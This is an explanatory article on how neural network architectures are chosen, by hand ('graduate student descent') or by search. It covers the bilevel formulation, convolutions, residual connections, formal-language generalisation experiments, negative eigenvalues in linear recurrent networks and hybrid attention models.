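# Graduate student descent: how neural network architectures are searched for, and why their discrete structure matters for learning

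## Architecture, weights and the two searches

Graduate student descent is a joking name for the usual way of choosing a neural network's structure, in which a researcher tries a design, trains it, looks at the score, changes something and tries again. The name plays on gradient descent, the procedure that sets the numbers inside a network once its structure is chosen. So every trained network is the product of two searches, an automatic one over numbers and a much clumsier one over designs. For most of the field's history, people searched over designs by hand. Search programs now do some of this work, as do language-model agents, which write code, run experiments and act on the results.

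### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of sorting photographs of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the function should turn them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Nobody can write that function down directly, so people pick a general form with many blanks and use data to fill them in. The general form is the architecture, which specifies which operations the network uses, how many, and how they connect. The blanks are the weights, also called parameters.

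The smallest working part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. One common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a bend in the curve, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

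Designers arrange neurons in layers. In a fully connected layer, every input feeds every output. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) writes such a layer as $\sigma(Wz + b)$, where $z$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the list of offsets and $\sigma$ the activation function.

A convolution slides one small window of weights across the input, so the same local pattern gets the same response wherever it appears. A fully connected layer that turns Hanada's 30,000 numbers into 30,000 others needs 900 million weights, while a convolution with a window of 3 by 3 pixels, three colours in and three out, needs 81. But each output of a convolution depends on only a small part of the picture. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the width covered by $L$ stacked convolutions as $1 + (d-1)L$ pixels, where $d$ is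 the width of each window in pixels. With 3-pixel windows, it takes 50 layers before one output can depend on the full width of the picture, unless the network shrinks the picture between layers.

Recurrence suits sequences such as text or measurements over time. A recurrent layer takes in one item at a time, together with its own output from the previous step. An attention layer handles the whole sequence at once. It gives each item a weighted average of information from all the items, using averaging weights that it computes anew from each sequence. The usual formula is $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{n})V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables that the layer computes from the input using trained weights. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each item matches each other item, dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps the scores in a reasonable range, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to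 1. Transformers, the family of architectures behind current language models, are based on attention.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, $x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{Block}(x_l)$, where a block is one or more layers. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits this small change with making it possible to train networks hundreds or thousands of layers deep.

### Why a weight has a slope and a layer count has none

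Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and multiplies its input by it. The only training example has input 2 and correct output 6, so the right weight is 3. The error, or loss, is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one, $(2w - 6)^2$. At $w = 1$ the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so a small increase in $w$ lowers the loss by about 16 times that increase. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of the slope times a number that someone has chosen beforehand, called the learning rate or step size. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. With 0.25, the weight jumps to 5, where the loss is 16 again, and then alternates between 1 and 5 forever. With any larger learning rate, each step lands further from 3 than the last.

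With many weights the rule is the same:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha \nabla L(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of all the weights after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes, one for each weight. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the slopes to predict the change in loss for one step, $-\alpha \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$, which is negative wherever the gradient is not zero. The prediction holds only near the current weights, so a long step may not reduce the loss. The method works so well in large networks because one backward pass through the network, known as backpropagation, computes all the slopes together. For a network with a billion weights, this takes roughly as much computation as running the network a few times.

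The loss has a slope at $w = 1$ because the weight can also be 1.1, 1.01 or 1.001, and the ratio of the change in loss to the change in weight approaches a limit as the change in weight shrinks. Depth has no such slope, because there is no network with 3.001 layers. Someone can train a network with three layers and another with four and subtract the losses, but that takes two full training runs for a single comparison and doesn't show whether to replace the third layer with a convolution. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because the fourth layer adds weights that the smaller network lacks, so depth can't be changed while all the weights are held fixed. Choices between kinds of operation are harder still, because they have no natural order, as depths do, and there is nothing between a convolution and attention.

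### The nested problem

The two searches fit together in one formula. In nearly the notation of Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, a paper on automated architecture search:

$$\min_{a} \; L_{val}(w^*(a),\, a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w,\, a)$$

Here $a$ is an architecture, $w$ is a setting of its weights, and $L_{train}$ is the loss on the training data. $\arg\min_w$ means "the $w$ that makes what follows smallest", so $w^*(a)$ is the set of weights that perfect training would give architecture $a$. $L_{val}$ is the validation loss, the error on data kept out of training. The architecture search trains each architecture as well as possible and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss.

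*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) compares problems with this structure to that of a manufacturer who sets a wholesale price knowing that the retailer will then order whatever quantity suits the retailer best. Similarly, a network's designer chooses the architecture but has to accept the weights that training produces.

A toy example from Liu and colleagues shows why the nesting matters. Suppose an architecture $a$ with weight $w$ has training loss $(w - a)^2$ and validation loss $aw - 2a + 1$. Training sets $w = a$, which makes the validation loss $(a - 1)^2$, so the best architecture is $a = 1$. If we ignore the nesting and minimise the validation loss over $a$ and $w$ together, the loss can fall without limit. For example, $a = 10$ and $w = -100$ give a loss of −1,019, but training would never produce that weight, so the low loss is no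 guide to choosing an architecture.

The two searches use different losses because a large enough network can memorise its training examples. If the outer search also went by training loss, it would tend to choose the largest network available. Shukla and colleagues illustrate this on a synthetic dataset: as they add layers and neurons, the network's boundary between classes starts to form small islands around individual training points. Hanada warns against a common mistake, which is to choose an architecture by its score on a third set of data, the test set. That set is meant to estimate how the finished network will do on new cases, and the estimate is no longer reliable once the choice of architecture has been fitted to it.

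The formula treats $w^*(a)$ as a single setting of the weights, but several settings can reach the same training loss and still differ on validation data. Shukla and colleagues point out that a nested problem is then ambiguous until someone adds a rule for which solution counts. In practice, the search uses whatever weights the training run reached from its random starting point before it stopped, so each score that the outer search receives contains some noise.

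The outer search can cover billions of networks. When Liu and colleagues searched for image networks, they allowed eight options at each position: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling (which summarises a small patch by its maximum or its average), an identity that passes the input on unchanged, and a "zero" that means no connection. Because "zero" is an option, choosing what goes in each position also determines the wiring. Twelve positions with eight options each give $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, networks. If each took one hour to try on one GPU, the kind of chip that does most training, trying them all would take about 7.8 million GPU-years, or nearly eight years on a million GPUs. A thirteenth position would multiply that time by eight. One hour is also an optimistic guess. Liu and colleagues took 1.5 GPU-days to train their selected image network from scratch, and at that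 rate trying all the 12-position networks would take more than 280 million GPU-years.

A search doesn't have to try every design. If one design in a hundred is good enough, 300 random picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one that is, however many billions of designs there are. The difficulty of the search depends on how rare good designs are, which can't be worked out from the total number.

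### Where the phrase comes from

The earliest use of *graduate student descent* that Wiktionary lists is a tweet from 6 April 2011, in which Kat Scott offered it as the phrase of the day and explained it as "Optimization through graduate student tweaking." Scott may well have heard it from someone else. Wiktionary attributes the phrase to the computer scientist David McAllester, citing a December 2011 slide deck in which Nicolas Pinto quotes him saying it, and a later tweet by Tim Vieira, who got "Graduate Descent" from McAllester the same year.

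By 2014, "grad student descent" was a lecture-room joke. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization for Machine Learning*, Adams (2014) asks how people currently search for good settings, answers "Black magic", and lists grid search (trying every combination on a regular grid), random search and grad student descent. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) give the fullest definition in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*. Several graduate students are assigned to find an architecture or other settings. They start from a baseline or an earlier record-holder and modify it by trial and error. When a change brings a small gain, they keep going in that direction until they reach a local optimum, which is "often a publishable result". The definition is part of a complaint that researchers tend to come up with explanations after they have the results.

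Mark Saroufim, an engineer at Facebook, told Software Engineering Daily (2021) that he had coined the term in an article. The tweet is ten years older, but Saroufim gave the joke a new emphasis by pointing out that a lab with many students can run many experiments in parallel, and only one of them has to work. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) still used the phrase in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a talk for an award that their 2016 paper had won. They put the phrase beside a chart of five finished training runs and a question mark where the sixth should go.

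The pun "graduate student descent" is only partly accurate. Like gradient descent, the student starts somewhere, makes small changes and can get stuck where every small change makes things worse. But gradient descent computes which way is down before it moves, while the student has to train the changed network to find out whether the change helped. Without a slope to follow, the student relies on experience. Negrinho, in *New York Times chat about architecture search and meta-learning*, compares the expert to a chef who designs a recipe, cooks it, tastes it and guesses which ingredient was to blame.

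### Architecture and the other settings

Usage of the word "hyperparameter" varies. Wiktionary defines graduate student descent as the manual choice of hyperparameters, while Gencoglu and colleagues list architecture and hyperparameters separately. A hyperparameter is anything someone sets before training starts, and Shukla and colleagues include architecture. They distinguish architectural settings such as the number of layers, optimisation settings such as the learning rate, and regularisation settings such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to discourage memorising. Liu and colleagues likewise call an architecture "a special type of hyperparameter", which has many more dimensions than a learning rate and is harder to optimise.

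The architecture still differs from the learning rate, which affects how training proceeds but is not needed to run the trained network. Without a record of the architecture, the weights are a long list of numbers with no meaning.

The loss also varies smoothly with the learning rate. In the one-weight example above, the loss after the first step is $16(1 - 8\alpha)^2$, which is lowest at $\alpha = 0.125$. Ordinary training doesn't use this curve, but Kartik Chandra, Audrey Xie, Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and Erik Meijer used gradient descent to tune settings such as its own step size, as AIhub's *#NeurIPS2022 outstanding paper* (2022) describes. The choice between a convolution and a pooling step has no such curve unless someone creates one by relaxation, which replaces the choice with an adjustable mixture of the options.

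The distinction between discrete architecture and continuous weights is not always sharp. The number of neurons in a layer is a whole number and part of the architecture, so strictly it has no derivative. But going from 512 neurons to 513 hardly matters, and people adjust the number much as they would a continuous setting. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (Abreu, 2019) records connections as the non-zero entries in a table of weights, so by its definition, training removes a connection when it drives a weight to exactly zero. A convolution is also a fully connected layer with restricted weights. In one dimension, as *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) explains, each row of its weight table repeats the row above, shifted by one place. A fully connected layer can therefore already express every function that a convolution of the same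 input and output size can. In the cat and dog example, replacing the fully connected layer with a convolution reduces the numbers gradient descent has to set from 900 million to 81.

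## What a structural choice changes in what training can learn

Replacing a fully connected layer with a convolution can greatly change what a network learns from a given set of examples, even though it doesn't let the network compute any new functions. Gradient descent changes the weights, and the architecture determines the parameter-function map, which is the rule for which function each setting of the weights computes.

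### From weights to functions

A single neuron is small enough that we can list the function each parameter setting produces. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them make the neuron output 0 for every input, and four make it output 1 for every input. The other eleven each give a different function, such as "both inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1". A random setting therefore gives a constant function 16 times out of 27.

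Other functions are impossible for this neuron with weights of any size. For example, it can't output 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. That would require $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. It would also require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. These sums contradict each other. A network with a second layer of neurons can compute this function.

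*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that large networks are lopsided in a similar way. The procedure that turns weights into a function is short. It puts the weights into the architecture and runs the network on every possible input, and the resulting functions can be extremely complicated. The paper argues that when a short, nonlinear procedure maps a huge number of settings to functions, simple functions should come up much more often than complicated ones. This would be an inductive bias, a tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. It would help explain why networks with more weights than training examples often do more than memorise.

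An architecture can affect learning in three ways. It limits which functions the weights can express, it affects how many examples training needs to pick out the right function, and it affects whether gradient descent reaches that function. A network can fall short in any one of these respects while doing well in the other two.

### Convolution against full connection

People usually credit the success of convolutions on images to a better inductive bias. This is hard to prove because a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, so a proof has to consider how the networks are trained as well as what they can express. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) found a way to construct such a proof in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*

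Their warm-up example has inputs of $d$ numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1. The correct label is the sign of that number. A convolution with a window one number wide uses the same weight at every position, so it can learn the rule from a single example. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position. After fewer than $d/2$ examples, more than half of the positions have held only zeros, and the network does no better than chance when the nonzero number appears at one of them. It therefore gets at least a quarter of new cases wrong.

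In the main result, each input consists of $2d$ independent random numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The label depends on whether the squares of the first $d$ numbers add up to more than the squares of the last $d$. To get the error below a certain fixed level, a fully connected network of any depth or width needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to $d^2$. A suitable two-layer convolutional network can do this with a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$.

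The proof uses rotations. Rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way is equivalent to describing the same points with different axes. A fully connected network starts by taking weighted sums of all its inputs. If its initial weights are Gaussian, every rotated version of them is equally likely, and Li and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent preserves this symmetry at every step. The network therefore needs the same number of examples to learn any rotated version of the task as to learn the original. But specifying a rotation in $d$ dimensions takes $d(d-1)/2$ numbers, and each label supplies only one bit of information for telling the versions apart.

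In a variant with numerical outputs, the correct output is a weighted sum of the squares of $d$ inputs, and the network has to learn the weights. With $d = 100$, a fully connected network needs at least 4,634 examples to reduce its squared error to a tenth of what it would get by always answering zero, while a suitable convolutional network needs at most 100.

These results cover ordinary gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights, but not Adam, a popular variant that scales the step for each weight separately, which makes its steps depend on the choice of axes. Fully connected networks trained with Adam still have a weaker symmetry, because they learn equally well when the pixels of every picture are shuffled in the same way. Li and colleagues use this symmetry in a task where each input is a row of black pixels containing two white ones, and the network has to tell whether the white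 pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. For a row of 10,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 1,000 examples to get its average error down to a quarter. A convolutional network has a 99.9% chance of making no errors after 12 examples, provided training finds weights that fit them.

Li and colleagues also trained real networks on 32-by-32-pixel images, labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of neurons per layer, both on random noise and on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. Even the photographs had artificial labels, so it is unclear how large the gap would be for ordinary categories such as cats and dogs. It is also unclear how well larger networks and more data can make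 up for the missing structure.

### A deeper network that trains worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives a well-known case in which gradient descent is the bottleneck. They trained plain convolutional networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The deeper network did worse on both the test images and the training images, so overfitting does not explain the result.

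The 56-layer network can express anything the 20-layer one can. It could copy the 20 trained layers and have the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, which would give the same training error as the shallower network. Gradient descent didn't find this solution or any other that was as good. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training photographs. A plain 18-layer network had a validation error of 27.94%, and a 34-layer one had 28.54%.

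Residual connections fix this by adding the block's input back to its output. If a block should ideally leave its input unchanged, a plain block has to learn weights that reproduce the input, while a residual block only has to push its weights to zero. With residual connections, the error was 27.88% for 18 layers and 25.03% for 34. The connections added no weights, so the improvement can't come from a larger network. Kaiming He and colleagues also found that the residual blocks changed their inputs fairly little, which fits the idea that leaving the input unchanged is a good starting point.

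Two networks can express the same functions and still train differently. In a toy example, each network has two layers with one weight each, $u$ and $v$, and trains on the earlier task with input 2 and correct output 6. The plain version computes $2uv$ and the residual version computes $2(1+u)(1+v)$, so both can multiply the input by any number. The plain version's loss is $(2uv - 6)^2$, and its slope with respect to $u$ is $4v(2uv - 6)$. When both weights are zero, this slope is zero, as is the slope with respect to $v$, so gradient descent never changes the weights even though the loss is 36. At the same starting point, the residual version's loss is 16 and the slope with respect to each weight is −16, so gradient descent changes both weights on the first step.

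The toy network fails because its slopes vanish, but Kaiming He and colleagues found slopes of a healthy size in their plain networks. Training three times as long didn't help. They guessed that very deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but left the cause for later work. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that the repair works than of why it was needed.

They also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10. Its training error fell below 0.1%, so depth no longer kept gradient descent from fitting the training data. But its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the best run with 110 layers. They argued that the larger network overfit because 19.4 million weights were too many for such a small dataset.

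### Memory and the rules a network learns

Test images are usually the same size as the training images, but many rules also apply to inputs much longer than any in training. For example, someone who knows how to reverse a 40-letter word can reverse a 500-letter one. Several rules may fit the short training examples equally well, and the architecture affects which one the network learns.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to see whether a network's type of memory predicts which rules it learns. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies formal languages by the simplest machine that can recognise them. A machine with a fixed number of states can track whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. Reversing a string requires a stack, where the last item in is the first out. Writing a string twice requires a tape,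 which the machine can reread from the start.

The experiment compared five networks: a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that allow it to count), a transformer, an RNN with a stack and an RNN with a tape. They were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The scores below are the percentage of output symbols that were correct. Each is the best of ten random starts, because Delétang and colleagues wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the rule at all. Guessing gives 50%, or 20% for bucket sort.

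| Task | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | RNN with stack | RNN with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (odd or even number of ones) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Bucket sort (sort by counting symbols) | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

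The three kinds of RNN mostly follow the hierarchy. Delétang and colleagues looked inside the RNN with a stack and found that it reversed strings in the expected way, pushing symbols until the input ended and then popping them off. *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts how researchers have found many recognisable algorithms like this one in trained networks. None of the networks learned to multiply, probably because multiplication takes more steps than they perform.

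Transformers and LSTMs don't fit the hierarchy well. The transformer could sort, which depends only on how many of each symbol there are, but it failed on parity, one of the simplest tasks. Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so designers add a position encoding, which is a set of numbers marking each item's place. Delétang and colleagues tried five options, including no encoding, and suspect that longer strings produce values that the later layers did not receive in training. On the reversal task, the activity in the transformer's first layer looked much the same for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

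These scores depend on both what an architecture can express and what gradient descent finds, so a low score doesn't prove that no setting of the weights would work, as Delétang and colleagues point out. But the failing networks still failed with more training data, even when they were large enough to fit the training strings perfectly.

Later work has revised parts of this account. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* had the networks transform one string into another, while the underlying theory is about machines that accept or reject strings. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) tested acceptance directly, and the RNN and LSTM again often beat the transformer. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) points out that the tape network owed its best scores to a move that jumps along the tape by exactly the length of the input. People had built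 that move in by hand, so the perfect score for writing a string twice is partly due to their design.

The transformer's failure on the same task also depends on the set-up. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to copy strings of up to 50 tokens (units such as letters or pieces of words) and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The copies were almost perfect with a position encoding that limits some attention heads to the most recent tokens and gives others no position information. Their transformer generated one token at a time and received its earlier output as input, while the main experiments of Delétang and colleagues didn't feed the output back in.

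Many of the better position encodings work by training the network on all the position values it will need later, for example by using random positions up to a chosen maximum. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* notes that this maximum then limits how far the learned rule extends. A network can instead find the right place by matching content, as the copying transformer does.

### The parity example

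A small structural choice can make a rule such as parity impossible to learn. Many recent alternatives to the transformer are linear recurrent networks, which update their memory by multiplying it and adding to it, with no activation function between steps. Chips can therefore process many steps in parallel, which is difficult with an older recurrent network such as the LSTM.

In the simplest case the memory is a single number $h$, and each new input $x_t$ multiplies it by a factor:

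$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

The memory starts at $h_0 = 1$, with $a(0) = 1$ and $a(1) = -1$, so a zero leaves it unchanged and a one flips its sign. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, which has three ones, the memory goes to −1, −1, 1 and −1. $h_t$ is −1 raised to the number of ones so far, so it is 1 when that number is even and −1 when it is odd. This is exact for inputs of any length, because the memory only ever holds 1 or −1.

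Now suppose the factor has to lie between 0 and 1. After $k$ ones the memory is $a(1)^k$. With $a(1) = 0.9$, it goes 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. A final step could in principle label 0.9 odd, 0.81 even and 0.729 odd, but the values get closer together, and a computer can store only finitely many of them. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 and then rounding never increases the memory, so it must eventually stop changing. From then on the memory is the same after $k$ ones as after $k + 1$, so the final step gives both the same label and gets one of them wrong. With a factor of exactly 0 or 1, the memory stops changing sooner.

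The network could instead count the ones by adding, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, and check at the end whether the total is odd. But the total keeps growing, so it eventually needs more than any fixed number of bits, and the final step has to learn a function that keeps alternating between 0 and 1 as the total grows. The impossibility therefore depends on assuming finite precision and inputs of any length.

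*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves this for networks with any fixed number of layers and memories of many numbers. In these networks, a matrix, or table of numbers, replaces the factor $a$, and the matrix's eigenvalues replace the value of $a$. An eigenvalue is the number by which a matrix multiplies a vector that it only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and it is negative if the vector is reversed. Under the same two assumptions, a linear recurrent network can solve parity only if at least one layer can produce a negative or complex eigenvalue.

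Mamba and DeltaNet, two widely used linear recurrent designs, kept their eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range down to −1. In Mamba, the change replaces a factor $s$ with $2s - 1$, which adds no weights or computation and still can't make the memory blow up. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256 bits, scoring guessing as 0 and perfect answers as 1. In the best of three runs, the wider range raised Mamba's score from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1.000.

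Repeatedly multiplying by −1 switches a number between two values, so it can't by itself count in threes. No other real factor can either, because 1 leaves the memory unchanged and the rest make it shrink or grow. Rotating the memory by a third of a turn returns it to its starting point after three steps, and two reflections in a row make a rotation. DeltaNet's matrices can act as reflections, while Mamba's can only multiply each number in the memory separately. With the wider range, DeltaNet's score on arithmetic with remainders, such as the remainder of a sum after division by 5, rose from 0.314 to 0.971, while Mamba's rose only from 0.095 to 0.241.

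The change made much less difference on ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and the wider range gave about the same results overall, with slightly worse predictions on the validation text. DeltaNet did predict code and mathematics better, where keeping track of a changing state is more likely to matter.

### Copying and recall

Computing parity takes one bit of memory however long the input is, but copying takes memory that grows with the input, so a network with a fixed-size memory can't reliably copy long inputs. Jelassi and colleagues prove this by counting. There are $26^{300}$ strings of 300 letters, or about $2^{1410}$. A network with 1,000 bits of memory has only $2^{1000}$ possible states when it finishes reading, and it produces the same copy for every string that leaves it in the same state. If all strings are equally likely,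 it can copy at most about one in $2^{410}$ correctly.

A transformer keeps an entry for every token it has processed. To copy a string, it can find where the last few tokens it produced appear in the original, then output the token that comes next. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies this way, and its size grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Trained transformers seem to use a similar method, since their accuracy began to fall when the test strings contained the same run of five or more tokens twice, which made the match ambiguous.

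Having enough memory doesn't guarantee that a network learns to use it. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million weights, to copy strings of up to 300 tokens. The transformers learned from about a hundredth of the examples that Mamba needed. The researchers then gave language models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size.

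The position of the question also matters. In another test, the model had to find a short sequence in a longer one and report what followed it. When the short sequence came after the longer one, a fixed-memory network would have had to store everything in case it was needed, and such networks did badly on inputs longer than those in training. When the short sequence came first, they could ignore everything that didn't match, and they solved the task perfectly even on longer inputs.

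A transformer's record of everything it has read takes up a lot of memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory that one layer needs after 32,000 tokens. Standard attention needs 512 mebibytes, and a common memory-saving version needs 128. The paper's recurrent layer needs 1.05, however long the text is. The computation for each new token also grows with the length of the text in an attention layer but stays constant in a recurrent one.

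### Why recent language models mix the two

Attention is good at recall and has trouble tracking a state that changes over many steps. Merrill and colleagues illustrate this with the shell game, in which someone keeps swapping five objects and the player has to say where one of them ended up. A transformer could handle one swap per layer, but then a longer game would need a deeper network. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can play games of any length. A recurrent layer can, provided that it can carry out a swap, and that again depends on negative eigenvalues. Multiplying a pair of numbers by the matrix on the left swaps them, while the matrix on the right replaces both with their average, after which nothing can tell them apart:

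$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The swap has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the average has 1 and 0. Merrill and colleagues used Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose memory can also fade. Its standard form allows the average but not the swap. Doubling one term in the update makes the swap possible.

Some tasks need both tracking and recall. In one test, a program stored a long list of bits and five variables that pointed to places in the list, then swapped the variables many times. The model had to give the bit that one of the variables pointed to after the swaps. This takes tracking to follow the variables and recall to find the bit. A transformer and a purely recurrent network both got worse as the programs grew, while a hybrid with both kinds of layer stayed essentially perfect. Without negative eigenvalues,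 the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, where guessing gives 50%.

In 2025 and 2026, several developers were training large hybrid language models, including Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. These models also differed from earlier ones in other ways, so it was hard to tell how much the mix of layers contributed. Merrill and colleagues therefore took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, keeping nearly everything else the same. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, which tests the use of information in long texts, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with Olmo 3's 70.9, when both models used the same method to adapt to long texts. But the hybrid scored slightly lower on two tests of code and mathematics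 that had played no part in developing Olmo 3.

A second experiment compared the architectures under tighter control, in models of up to about a billion weights. Merrill and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as the model and its training data grow:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The clearest difference was in $B$, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, so the hybrid learned more from each token. The fitted curves imply that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion weights, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The larger figure is a long extrapolation. For a training run of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the margin of error on the predicted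 difference in loss included zero.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that expressive power explains the gain. Text may involve a great many small tasks, and an architecture with no compact way to do one of them has to approximate it with something like a large lookup table, which takes more examples to learn. But in one of their own experiments, Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues improved with scale almost exactly as well as the version with them, even though it did much worse on the swapping tests. They also mention more stable training as a possible cause. Memory savings and the need for recall are firmer reasons for mixing the two kinds of layer than any general link between expressive power and better language models.

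None of this theory gives the right proportion of attention layers, so people still find it by trying several. Merrill and colleagues compared hybrids in which one layer in two, four or eight was attention, at seven model sizes. One in eight did as well as anything in the smallest models, but one in four was the best overall choice in larger ones. Spacing the attention layers evenly worked better than putting most of them in the middle. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that the proportion barely affected how well models predicted text, but it did affect recall. Recall scores were between 0.1 and 0.35 with no full attention, and rose to about the transformer's 0.42 in most designs with one attention layer in four.

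## What to build in and what to leave to data and scale

A designer who knows something about a task can build that knowledge into the architecture or leave it to be learned in training. In image classification, for example, neighbouring pixels are related, and a cat is still a cat after it moves to the left. A convolution has both facts built in, while a fully connected layer has to learn them from examples, which takes more data and compute. But the fully connected layer can also learn patterns that the designer never thought of.

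### The case for generality

People who prefer general structures usually cite Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But vastly more compute soon becomes available, and systems full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to use it well.

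In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton advises building in only search and learning, and using them to find everything else.

The essay's example from computer vision is less clear-cut. Researchers threw out hand-made detectors for edges and other features, but the networks that replaced them kept convolution and, in Sutton's words, "certain kinds of invariances". These networks have much less built-in knowledge than the earlier methods but a good deal more than a fully connected network, and Sutton doesn't say how much is too much.

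James Betker goes further in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), concluding that the dataset determines how a model behaves and that everything else is a means of using compute efficiently to approximate the dataset. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker had noticed that models trained on the same data for long enough end up behaving the same way. A large enough convolutional image generator, for example, produces the same images as one built on a transformer. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* takes a similar view of the field's history. It describes each milestone as the first large-scale use of a new source of data: ImageNet, the web, people, and verifiers such as calculators and compilers, which can check a model's answers.

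Betker's post contains no measurements, and its claim applies only to models with enough weights and training time. Most of the practical argument is about models that don't yet meet those conditions. Some differences between architectures remain even in models that do. For example, a linear recurrent network without negative or complex eigenvalues can't learn parity for inputs of every length, whatever dataset it is trained on.

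### The case for structure

Defenders of built-in structure mostly accept that general networks can improve with scale, but worry about the resources this takes. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, points out that reducing inductive bias requires more data, more computation and larger models. Neyshabur would also like networks to learn their own biases, while keeping whatever core bias makes convolution work.

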